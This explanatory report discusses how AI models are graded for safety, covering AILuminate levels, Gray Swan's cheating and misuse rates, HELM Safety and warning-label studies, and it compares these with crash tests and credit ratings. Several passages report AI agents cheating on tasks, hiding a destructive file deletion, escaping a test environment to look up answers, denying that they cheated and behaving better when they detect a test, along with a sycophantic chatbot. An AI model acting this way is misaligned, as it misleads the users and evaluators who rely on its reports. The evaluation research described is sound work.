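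AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. A companion site, AI Safety Claims, examined what those companies claimed about their own models. Stein-Perlman last updated both sites in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research for its July 2026 grades, but its staff had to add the newer papers themselves.

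## Ratings of individual models and agents

A company's grade can hide large differences between its models. Google DeepMind received a C in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, but that grade would not help a business choose among three Gemini models that cheat on ordinary tasks at very different rates. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on such tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0 percent of runs for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

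One model can also behave differently from one product to the next. Most chatbots combine a model with filters and a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found weaknesses in child safety and largely addressed them by changing the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. A company that built a homework app on Fable 5 would write its own system prompt, so its app would not get that fix automatically. A model's grade is therefore reliable only for the setup the grader tested.

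### How AILuminate sets its five levels

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of technology companies and academics, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on a benchmark called AILuminate. The grader sends the chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of specialized AI models then judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the score is the percentage of answers that do (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

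Only the top level has a fixed cutoff. The others depend on a reference score, which comes from small models that anyone can download. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores, so at least two small models always earn a Good or better. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems in English, and MLCommons has also published a trial version in Chinese with 15 unnamed systems.

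| Grade | Violating answers | English systems | Chinese systems (trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | 4 | 3 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 8 | 10 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 1 | 0 |

If the reference gives 120 violating answers to 12,000 prompts and a chatbot gives 100, the chatbot earns a Good. If better small models bring the reference down to 60, the same chatbot drops to Fair. AILuminate can therefore raise its standard without the years of rule-making that the EU needs to rescale an energy label, but a Good from one year may not be equivalent to a Good from another. Very Good could also disappear as a separate grade. If the reference fell to 0.2 percent, half of it would be 0.1 percent, so any system that met the standard for Very Good would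 also meet the standard for Excellent.

No system was rated Excellent at first, just as class A on the new energy labels started out empty. More than half of the English systems share one grade, so the grades distinguish few of the products a buyer would compare. Two Claude 3.5 models, Google's small Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE were rated Very Good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was rated Good. OLMo was the only system rated Poor. It is an older research model that MLCommons included to show that the test was hard enough for a system to fail.

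AILuminate graded Mistral Large Fair without a filter on its answers and Good with one, which shows buyers how much the filter improves the grade. But AILuminate does not measure whether answers are helpful, so refusing harmless questions does not lower a chatbot's grade. Ghosh and colleagues do forbid developers from training a model to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics.

The automated judges also make mistakes, more often marking safe answers as unsafe than missing unsafe ones. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error around one system's score can span several grades. The same judges score the reference models, which cancels part of the error. MLCommons also describes its middle grade, Good, inconsistently. Its results page calls it a "competitive" level of safety, while MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls it the "minimum acceptable" level.

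The main safety test is still at version 1.0 and covers English and French. Its published English grades are for models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A newer draft test, version 0.5, measures how systems hold up when users try to get around their safeguards. According to MLCommons, all 39 models tested did worse on it than in normal use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that some fell by a full level or more. MLCommons withholds the models' names while the test is in development, so these results cannot yet affect which model anyone chooses.

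### Ratings of chatbots for children

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, also rates the risk of AI products. Its reviewers judge each product on eight principles, including fairness, data use and child safety, according to Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media*. They rate a product as a child would experience it, including its age settings.

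Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement* (2024) rated Claude minimal risk, Google's Gemini low risk and the search chatbot Perplexity high risk. The group's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini high risk. Reviewers thought that both were the adult product with some extra safety features. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) also faulted the teen version for inconsistent protections and a lack of mental health support.

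Gemini's rating changed from low risk in 2024 to high risk in 2025, but the reviews covered different products. The 2024 review covered the general chatbot, and the 2025 reviews covered versions that Google offered specifically to minors, which invites a stricter standard. The change therefore does not show that Gemini became more dangerous. A parent who remembered only "Gemini, low risk" would not know that the rating applied to the general chatbot.

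There is some evidence that Google changed Gemini after the bad rating. Google said its safety features were continuously improving, according to Vitrina's *Gemini's AI*. It also acknowledged that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards. But this is the company's own account, and in January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) rated Gemini for schools High Risk on keeping children and teenagers safe.

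Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a larger change in late 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with those characters. Common Sense Media had already rated companion apps of this kind Very High Risk, but parents had also sued the company over harm to their children and regulators were asking questions, so the rating was at most one pressure among several.

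### Rates instead of letters

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and it publishes a rate for each hazard but no overall letter grade. The cheating benchmark covers 20 models. It puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

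OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

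The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance. The gap between Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, is about one run in 330, which is too small to base a purchase on. Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. An agent with a rate of 4 percent might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or every time in one and never in the other 24. That difference matters to a company whose work resembles the one scenario.

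One reason to measure cheating on ordinary tasks is that a model that cheats on them may also misbehave when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) reports this concern in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Two of Gray Swan's other benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to misuse a model gets past its safeguards.

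| Model | Cheating | Chemical weapons misuse | Biological weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These three models rank in the same order each time, so a single letter grade for each would order them correctly. It would not show, however, that Neon's rate is ten times Astra's for cheating but only about twice Astra's for biological misuse. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranked the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the strongest were more than a hundred times as costly to defeat as the weakest.

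The ranking of other models depends on the hazard. HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University, scores models from 0 to 1. The Future of Life Institute used the November 2025 HELM Safety results in its Safety Index.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (self-harm and abuse) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
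| AnthropicRedTeam (hostile conversations) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| XSTest (balancing helpfulness and caution) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With a cutoff of 0.90 for an A, both models get one. The A would hide Gemini's 0.65 on harmful requests, which matters a great deal to someone running a public chatbot. It would also hide Gemini's small lead on XSTest, which might matter more to a hospital whose staff ask innocent questions that sound alarming. Grok-4 would get a B for its average of 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on harmful requests. An organization that grades AI models could adapt CMS's cap on hospital stars and refuse an A to any model that scores below a set minimum on one test.

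A similar split appears in newer models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its best model yet at resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. But it was slightly worse than Anthropic's Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall, and somewhat more likely to go along with misuse by users. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers might prefer Mythos 5.1, while one that worries about misuse by its own users might prefer Opus 5.

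### Strengthening only the tested side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side of a car hits a rigid barrier. Carmakers redesigned their cars to do well on it, but some strengthened only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a top rating on both sides, and the Toyota RAV4 would have earned a Poor on the passenger's side.

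The improvement on the driver's side was real, so this was the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts rather than gaming. IIHS responded in 2017 by rating the passenger's side too, and ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first round earned the top rating.

AILuminate also tests only some of the ways people use chatbots. It sends single text prompts, written to resemble those of people with little or moderate expertise, and does not cover long conversations. Ghosh and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker would get unsafe answers much more often. The EU's vacuum cleaner test had a similar gap between the laboratory and actual use, but IIHS found an inexpensive way to measure such a gap, by running an ungraded test very similar to the graded one. An organization that grades chatbots could take a chatbot's best category, ask the same questions in the tenth turn of a conversation,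 and publish the difference in results.

### Near-perfect scores and leaked answers

Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and Stanford HAI suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences. Much of this clustering reflects real progress, since models from 2023 scored lower. HELM Safety scores are also averages of several tests, and scores on the individual tests are more spread out. On HarmBench, for example, the six models that the Future of Life Institute listed ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

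On other tests, models reach the limit of what the test can measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had apparently done so on a test of AI-run influence campaigns, and classed the result as inconclusive. A letter scale has no grade for an inconclusive result, although a grader could print "inconclusive" in place of a letter.

High scores can also come from leaked questions. If the test items are in a model's training data, the model may do well on them and badly on similar ones. MLCommons says it publishes 12,000 prompts per language for practice and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. Gray Swan also keeps its items private. But a grader testing a model on the developer's own servers has to send the questions there, so MLCommons refreshes the prompts and can permanently ban developers who break its rules. It checks compliance partly through the developers' own declarations.

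Agents can also look up answers during a test. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while searching for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, InternetUA reported. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Without a warning against cheating, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. The strictest warning sharply reduced cheating but did not end it. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five leading models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

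Cheating on a test of dangerous skills has the unusual effect of making a model's safety grade worse, because a model that copies an answer on a hacking test looks more skilled, and so more dangerous, than it is. It would also look more capable to a buyer who wanted a security assistant. The pass rate alone doesn't reveal either error, so the grader has to read the records of what the agent did, as Kouremetis did.

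### Choosing which results to show

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a popular site that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some developers could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models. Equal rules do not remove the bias, because the best of many noisy results tends to overstate a model's quality.

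Suppose a mediocre model has a 25 percent chance of getting an A by luck each time a grader tests it. A developer that submits five nearly identical versions and publishes only the best result has a 76 percent chance of an A, even though the model is no better and every published number is accurate. A grader can prevent this by publishing every result or by allowing one submission per release.

Developers can also decline to take part. MLCommons lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out. Gray Swan aims to test each new release itself, but its misuse benchmarks include 54 models while its cheating benchmark includes 20.

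Even when every result is public, the developer chooses which to emphasize. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, reports that the model was less effective at blocking prompt injection and worse at handling self-harm risks than before. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic disclosed these declines beneath a reassuring headline. The two accounts of prompt injection can differ because they draw on different tests, which is another reason for a grader to name the test next to the grade.

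### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested, and OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose an agent cheats on 10 percent of real jobs but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60 percent of test runs, its measured cheating rate is 4 percent. If its successor cheats just as often on real jobs but recognizes 90 percent of test runs, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, which would look like a large safety gain. The effect may also differ between models, so it could change their ranking as well as their scores.

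Tests drawn from real work are harder for a model to recognize as tests. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the company's Sol model. This is stronger evidence than invented scenarios provide, but only a developer or a large customer has records of such work. An outside grader would need access to them, much as CMS needed payroll records to check how many nurses worked in nursing homes.

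### A grade that lasts a few weeks

New York waits about a year to reinspect a restaurant with an A, but AI ratings need updating much more often. Gray Swan's list of newest reports includes five models released in nine days in November 2026: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (November 10), Hydrogen (November 12) and Neon (November 18), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (both November 17). Its tracker had results for all five within about two weeks of the last release. That is quick, but it still leaves buyers without a grade when a model is new and attracts the most attention.

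Slow graders end up rating products that few people still choose. Buyers could also easily take the results for GPT-6 Astra as a guide to GPT-6.2 Astra because the names are so similar. MLCommons sensibly treats a system as untested if it gains a new system prompt after passing the test, and requires anyone who publishes results from a retired version of the benchmark to call them "obsolete". A model's grade could also show the date and the exact version, and expire when the developer replaces the model.

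Because grades are short-lived, developers gain more from improvements that last beyond one model. A filter added to raise one model's grade brings in customers for a few weeks and may need adjusting for the next release. A better training method can carry over to every later model, so it justifies a larger investment. Anthropic addressed a child safety problem on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, and it is working on the same problem in the training of future models.

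## How people respond to labels on AI

Even an accurate, up-to-date AI grade may not change what people do. Researchers have tested how people react to several kinds of label on AI, including warnings, certification marks and accuracy scores. In one large experiment, warnings on a chatbot that flattered its users made people trust it slightly less but did little to reduce its influence on them.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

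Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,610 people online who had been in a personal dispute, such as one over excluding someone. Each participant discussed the dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. In earlier experiments, this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, had made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict.

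One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

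| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

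Even the largest of these effects is small. If you picked one person at random from the flattery-warning group and one from the group with no label, the person who saw the warning would report less moral trust about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning did nothing. The "AI, not human" banner, the kind of disclosure recent bills focus on, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

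Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Before collecting data, the researchers decided to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if they could rule out effects larger than 0.15. Of the four results for the flattery warnings in the last two rows, only the strongest warning's effect on willingness to make amends meets that standard. The margins of error for the other three allow improvements of 0.17 to 0.20. People's belief that they were right also fell nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance. The warnings may therefore have weakened the flattery's influence a little, but a large protective effect is very unlikely.

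The warnings may have done so little for several reasons. Earlier research found that flattery between people works even when the listener knows it is insincere. People also tend to think general warnings apply to others. The flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not change how much people felt this way during the conversation.

The experiment had no chatbot that gave balanced advice, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's effect the warnings removed. Participants also could not switch to another chatbot. But a poor safety grade inside an app someone has already opened would work much like these banners. It might persuade a few people not to come back but would do little for those who kept talking. A grade would protect more people if they saw it before choosing a chatbot, or if it led the developer to fix the model.

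### Certification marks

Certification marks change people's opinions more than these warnings did, at least for fictional products. In three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), people read about a fictional AI system, such as MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of what it meant. Participants rated the system from 1 to 7.

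Among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised the intention to use the system by 1.1 points. Among 232 people recruited the same way, it raised it by 2.2 points, or 2.5 if the label also listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The most reliable estimate is much smaller, about 0.6 points, and comes from 846 people chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

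Each person in the British sample rated two systems in turn. Half the participants rated a certified system first and an uncertified one second. The others rated two uncertified systems.

| Average rating | First system, certified | First system, uncertified | Second system, after a certified one | Second system, after an uncertified one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
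| Trust in its good intentions | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

People were less willing to use an uncertified system if they had just seen a certified one. If real customers behaved this way, a certificate would put pressure on developers without one. But the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label. Developers rarely mention that a product lacks a certificate, so buyers may excuse its absence, as Los Angeles diners seem to have excused missing grade cards.

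Scharowski (2023) found in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* that a label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The label mattered as much for a music recommender as for a system that screens job applicants.

By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found in a preregistered online experiment that trust seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This exception may explain why the studies disagree, because De Almeida and colleagues gave the British participants a reason to trust the issuer by telling them that a foundation specializing in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. A new AI grader would have to earn that trust. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people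 least understood the seals they most wanted, which showed that someone had verified the system.

The wording of a label may matter less than who backs it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The word used made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong, how confident they would feel driving with it, or whether they intended to use it.

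Answers differed on only two of the eight questions about accepting the technology. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to say it would be easy to learn and that it cared about their well-being. The ease-of-learning result barely reached statistical significance, and with eight questions there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will do so by luck. The well-being result is stronger, but the guidelines had described trustworthy AI as caring about ethical norms, which may have suggested that answer. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no label.

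### Trusting the right system

A label that makes people trust AI more helps them only if the AI deserves that trust. Suppose 500 people use a careful agent that botches 1 job in 100, and 500 use a careless agent that botches 1 in 5. If each person gives their agent one job, the agents botch 105 jobs. A certification mark that made both agents look safer might bring each of them 100 new users, which would raise the total to 126. A grade that moved 100 people from the careless agent to the careful one would cut the total to 86, without making anyone trust AI more in general.

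To find out which of these a label does, researchers have to vary the quality of the AI as well as the label. De Almeida and colleagues varied only the label, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings on a single bad chatbot. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, varied both. They gave 330 people 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin mark was cancerous. For each one, people could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Each correct answer earned about 10 cents.

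Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much like an AI model that does well in tests and badly in real use. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time. The two middle columns of the table follow from the accuracy of the good and bad systems, and the last column shows how much better people did with the scores.

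| Bad systems out of ten | Correct if you pick any system | Correct if you pick one with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

People who saw the scores did not hand over more decisions to AI, but they chose better systems when they handed one over. This is the best evidence among these studies that an imperfect rating can help people choose the right AI rather than just trust AI more. But the benefit depended on how many of the systems were bad. When nine of the ten were bad, so were three of the four with a high score, and people would have done better to ignore the AI and answer themselves. A grader with the same error rate will mislead far more buyers when most products are bad.

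Another group of 30 people also saw a data-quality rating that let them identify the one good system every time. That system was right nine times out of ten, but they still handed over only 58 percent of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the label. Users of AI safety grades might behave the same way, although someone who avoids a well-graded system for fear of an accident has more at stake than the few cents in the experiment.

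### Germany's A to G label

German researchers have designed an AI label modeled on the EU energy label. The AI Ethics Impact Group, whose members included the ethics center of the University of Tübingen and the Stuttgart computing center HLRS, proposed it in April 2020 in a report published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung. A system would carry the same letters whatever it was used for, whether recommending songs or screening job applicants.

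An AI system gets a letter from A to G for each value, such as transparency. Assessors break the value into criteria, then into questions about the system, and then into possible answers they can check. For example, they might ask whether the developer has documented where its training data came from, with answers ranging from a full record to none. The answers determine the letter.

VDE, a German engineering association that writes technical standards, turned this into a formal specification. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, named the energy label for household appliances as the model (VDE, 2022). The published version, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value gets its own letter, which avoids the averaging problem of the federal hospital stars because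 an F for privacy is still visible next to an A for transparency. None of the five values deals specifically with misuse, such as whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon.

Other schemes have since incorporated the label. In 2024 the engineers' association IEEE launched a joint specification that combines VDE's work with IEEE's certification program and a framework from the group Positive AI. According to Casadomo (2024), the specification replaces pass/fail assessment with ratings on six principles, including human oversight, robustness and privacy, and is meant to be the basis for an AI trust label. VDE still promotes its 2022 specification, now alongside independent evaluations and a newer quality standard. That standard comes from MISSION KI, a project in which VDE worked with partners including PwC Germany and the Fraunhofer research organization, and it has an online testing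 portal for companies. In 2026 de Almeida and colleagues wrote that there was still no official, internationally accepted label for trustworthy AI.

### What 16 practitioners made of an AI label

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people a different set of AI labels that also looked like the energy label. The labels graded two image-recognition models on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness (how well a model performs on deliberately altered images), and combined the results into an overall score.

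Most interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and one compared it to shopping for a washing machine. But the combined score confused people who did not know how much each measure counted. Some did not know what a green rating meant, and one thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up. People could also misread an AI safety label that uses technical terms, and they might not realize they had.

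The labels also drew attention to the information they displayed. When the interviewees talked about their work in general, they mostly wanted AI that gave good results. Once they saw the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. A grader's choice of what to print on a label therefore influences what buyers care about as well as what they know.

Many interviewees wanted an independent central body to issue the labels, but nearly half worried that a certifier might be biased or that companies might trick the system. Only 16 people were interviewed, and 11 of them described themselves as engineers or experts in AI. Fischer and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists and social media, which probably attracted people who already liked the idea of labels. The interviews can show how a label might confuse people, but not how many people would use one.

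### From opinions to real choices

None of these studies followed real customers or firms after a grader published an AI grade, so they cannot show whether anyone would switch products because of a grade. Participants rated imaginary systems, used a chatbot the researchers had assigned to them, or played a market game for small sums. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closest to real behavior because participants' choices affected their pay.

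Polls can also overstate how much a label changes what people do, as refrigerator sales showed for the EU energy label. Grade cards did change how much Los Angeles diners spent, but diners saw them at the restaurant door. A researcher could test AI grades the way nursing home stars were tested, by comparing how much customers use models that score just above and just below a cutoff, before and after the grades come out.

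Many people who use AI could not act on a grade, because someone else chooses the model. An employer may buy one assistant for the whole company, a phone maker may build a model into its phones, and an app may run on a model that its users have never heard of. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees distinguished AI tools that people use at work from AI built into products. In the MyJob scenario, De Almeida and colleagues asked people whether they would use a system that screens job applications, but in real life the employer chooses that software, and an applicant who distrusts it can only decide not to apply.

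## Who pays the grader and what a grade triggers

Public agencies and nonprofits produce most of the grades described so far, and the companies they grade do not pay them. Borrowers, by contrast, pay for their own credit ratings, and governments have written those ratings into financial rules for decades. French home certificates share both features, but credit ratings have a much longer record, which includes a large and well-documented failure in 2007 and 2008.

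### How borrowers came to buy their ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On S&P's scale, AAA is the best rating and BBB is the lowest that counts as "investment grade". When John Moody published bond ratings in 1909, investors paid for them. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors copy ratings instead of buying them.

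By then bond ratings had legal force. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using approved agencies' ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. An issuer that wanted to sell to these buyers needed a rating even if nobody learned anything from it.

Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to test whether payment by issuers affects ratings. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from higher ratings. The study doesn't show whether the old ratings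 were too harsh or the new ones too generous, but the timing of the rise is hard to explain without the fees.

### Shopping for a better letter

Before the financial crisis, a bank selling a mortgage security could show it to several agencies, hear what rating each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. It usually owed the full fee only to the agency it hired. Even if every agency gave its honest opinion, investors saw the favorable ones. In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for the first review whether or not they got the job. An agency then lost less money by giving a harsh first opinion, but the bank could still choose which agency to hire.

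Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found signs of rating shopping. Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite for a more complex product. AAA securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. Griffin and his coauthors also found that an agency raised its ratings above its own model's result when its competitor used more lenient assumptions, so a second rating offers little protection if the agency giving it is trying to keep the customer.

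More competition may therefore make ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied corporate bonds as Fitch grew from a small agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In industries where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies' ratings rose, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputed this. It argued that Fitch's share was higher in certain kinds of industry, and found no link between that share and the level of ratings after controlling for this. This weakens the case that competition inflated corporate ratings, but the evidence on mortgage securities does not depend on Fitch's share.

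### What happened to the AAA mortgage securities

Banks built these products by pooling debts and selling the income in slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice could get an AAA rating even if the debts underneath were risky. A larger AAA slice meant more money for the bank, because AAA buyers accepted a low interest rate. If an agency's model supported a $60 million AAA slice in a $100 million pool and the agency allowed $72 million, the bank could sell another $12 million at that rate.

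Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it gave to 916 collateralized debt obligations, pools often made from slices of mortgage securities. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its model did, and it made the biggest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest slices. Before April 2007, 91 percent of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's own standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA slice had only the level of protection expected of a BBB rating.

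Deals with larger adjustments to the model's result later suffered more severe downgrades. Agencies are entitled to overrule a model, since an analyst may know something it leaves out, but if that explained the adjustments, the adjusted deals should have done no worse than the others.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the official US investigation, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. The payment model was only part of the cause. House prices fell nationwide, which had almost never happened in the agencies' data, so an honest agency would also have made many mistakes.

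### Does reputation keep a paid grader honest?

The rating agencies reply that their business depends on investors' trust, which no single fee is worth losing. For ordinary corporate bonds, the evidence tends to support them. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) reasoned that an agency protecting its best customers would delay their downgrades, so bond prices would fall well before the rating did. They found no substantial evidence of this and concluded that reputation mattered more than fees.

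Rating agencies had more reason to risk their reputations on mortgage securities than on corporate bonds. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), a theoretical paper, shows that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. SEC examiners also found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of a sample of 642 mortgage deals. An agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of business at once, whereas a manufacturer that issues a bond every few years has little leverage.

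The credit rating agencies kept their market after the 2008 financial crisis, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch still issue more than 90% of American ratings. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, so that investors would have less reason to want ratings they did not believe. When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, S&P argued that its promises of independence and objectivity were "puffery", sales talk too vague for investors to rely on.

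Evaluating AI looks more like rating mortgage securities than rating corporate bonds. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, the products change every few weeks, and there have been few serious accidents to check ratings against.

### Evaluators' ties to AI developers

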